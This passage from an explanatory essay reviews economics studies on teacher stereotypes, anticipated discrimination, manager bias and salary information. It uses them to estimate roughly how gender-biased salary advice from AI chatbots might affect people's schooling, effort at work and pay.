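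Gallen and Wasserman then estimated the effect of talking to seven professionals. They combined the number of times work/life balance would come up, the resulting change in expected hours, and an earlier estimate of how much pay people would give up to work less. The conversations would make the same job seem to pay 13.1% less to an average woman and 3.4% less to an average man. Part of this difference arises because women value shorter hours more. If professionals raised the subject with women only as often as they do with men, the figure for women would be about 6.3%. These figures are rough but larger than most of the gender gaps in models' salary advice.

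Even accurate advice can affect one group more than another if advisers mention a job's drawbacks to that group more often. For example, consulting does involve long hours, but advisers may tell women this more often than men, who might also want to know.

Teachers can influence students earlier and for longer. In *Implicit Stereotypes*, Carlana (2019) studied Italian pupils whose maths teachers had taken an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs words for men and women with words for science and the humanities. Psychologists disagree about how well such tests predict behaviour. The gap between boys' and girls' maths scores grew substantially more in classes whose teachers had stronger stereotypes. Girls in these classes also chose less demanding high schools, following their teachers' recommendations.

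Carlana attributes at least part of the effect to girls' lower confidence in their own mathematical ability. The stereotypes of literature teachers had no statistically significant effect on pupils. A maths teacher can affect a girl's choice of school by recommending one, but also by changing how well she thinks she can do over years of teaching her. A chatbot that a student consults occasionally can mainly make recommendations, though one that tutors her every week might come closer to a teacher's influence.

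### Expecting discrimination

Students may also avoid a subject because they expect employers to treat them unfairly, whatever the job pays on average. Lepage, Li and Zafar (2025), in *Anticipated Discrimination and Major Choice*, used student records from a large university in the American Midwest. Women were less likely than men to study science, technology, engineering, mathematics, business or economics. The women who did had higher ability on average, and they earned higher grades than men of equal ability.

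One would expect this pattern if women think that employers in these fields will doubt them, because only women who can present strong evidence of their ability would find the field worthwhile. But it could also have other causes, such as differences in what men and women enjoy, so Lepage and colleagues surveyed students. Women expected discrimination in pay and working conditions, particularly in these fields. These expectations helped explain women's choice of courses and intended majors, but not men's.

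The survey is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that changed women's expectations at random, but it suggests that a model could discourage women without quoting them lower salaries. For example, if a model warned women about bias in engineering whenever they asked about engineering salaries, the warning could affect them more than the salary figure.

Expecting discrimination can also lead people to do more. In *Anticipated Gender Discrimination and Grade Disclosure*, the same researchers studied students who could hide their grades. Women were less likely than men to hide them, and expected discrimination explained a sizeable part of the difference. A student who thinks an employer will underestimate her has more reason to show good grades, and perhaps to work harder to get them.

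*Statistical Discrimination and Optimal Mismatch in College Major Selection* (Batistich, Bond and colleagues, 2024) models a difficult major as both teaching skills and signaling ability. In the model, Black students may choose harder or easier majors than similar White students, depending on how much employers rely on group averages. The study found strong evidence that this kind of discrimination influences the choice. So a chatbot that made a group more pessimistic about employers wouldn't necessarily make that group study less or choose easier subjects.

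### Effort at work

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) found that a biased manager can reduce a worker's effort. The study followed new cashiers at a French grocery chain. It covered 34 stores, and the cashiers were on six-month trial contracts, according to NBER's *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017). Cashiers worked under different managers on different days, on a nearly random schedule, so the researchers could compare the same person under more and less biased managers.

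On days with a biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers showed no such change. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers performed significantly better than their colleagues. Over all days the two groups performed equally well, so a company that compared only the overall averages would have missed the problem.

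The apparent cause was that biased managers spent less time interacting with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. This could happen without the cashiers believing anything new about pay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bias can affect work within a single day, but weak evidence that a chatbot's salary figure would do the same.

Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, asked 2,060 employees of a large company in Southeast Asia to estimate what their managers and peers earned, and gave some of them accurate information about those salaries. They then tracked the employees' behaviour in company records, which, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, included when they clocked in and out, the emails they sent and their sales.

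Employees worked harder on average when they learned that their managers earned more than they had thought, but less hard when they learned the same about their peers. Recruiting Trends' *Is the Secret to Retention Higher Pay for Bosses?* (2018) reports that a 1% increase in a manager's perceived salary raised working hours by 0.15%.

Employees may have seen a manager's salary as pay they could eventually earn. Perez-Truglia told Carrier Management (2022), a trade publication, that the effect was strongest for jobs a few promotions away and faded for jobs employees couldn't realistically reach. This fits the theory that effort depends on the expected gain from promotion, but the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

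If the effect works equally in both directions, a woman who believed a chatbot that understated her manager's pay by 5% would work about 0.75% less, or 18 minutes less in a 40-hour week. But if she believed a chatbot that understated the pay of her colleagues in the same job, she might work harder.

### From these experiments to a chatbot

Jensen's results allow a rough estimate of how a biased salary figure could affect schooling. If a chatbot understated pay after secondary school by 1% and a boy fully believed it, the return to schooling would look 45 pesos smaller to him. At the rate in Jensen's experiment, he would complete about 0.02 fewer years of school, or four or five school days. An 8% error, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gender gap in negotiation advice, would lower the perceived return by 358 pesos, almost as much as Jensen's information raised it, and he would complete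 about a fifth of a year less.

This estimate depends on what else the chatbot gets wrong. If it understated pay both with and without secondary school by 8%, the return to secondary school would look only 104 pesos smaller, and the loss would be less than 0.06 years of schooling. The calculation also applies results from boys in one country in 2001 to a different source of information, so it is more useful for judging the rough size of the effect than for predicting it.

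How much a user trusts the figure could matter as much as its size. Jensen's interviewers visited schools, explained that the numbers came from a survey and invited questions. The New York students saw official statistics too. Many revised their own expected earnings by a lot, but their revisions only loosely matched the errors that the statistics corrected. They responded more when the information was more specific. A chatbot's answer can be about the user's own job, city and experience, so people might give it more weight than a national average. But people in the British trial of GPT-4o said they followed career advice less often than the other kinds of advice the researchers compared.

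The boys in Jensen's study heard the figures in one interview, while the pupils in Carlana's had the same teacher for much longer. Averaging a chatbot's answers to repeated questions would remove some of the random variation, but not a consistent bias. With the models that Born and colleagues tested, a man would get a higher answer than an otherwise identical woman 54% to 65% of the time if each asked once. If each asked seven times and averaged the answers, his average would be higher about 60% to 85% of the time, assuming that the answers are independent and the bias stays the same.

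Age is probably the main limit on how much salary advice affects education. The boys in Jensen's study were about to decide whether to leave school. Even among the New York students, Wiswall and Zafar's estimate of how much expected earnings affect subject choice nearly doubled when they left out third-year students, for whom switching was harder. Most people who ask what salary to request have already finished their education, so a biased answer is more likely to affect their pay than their schooling.
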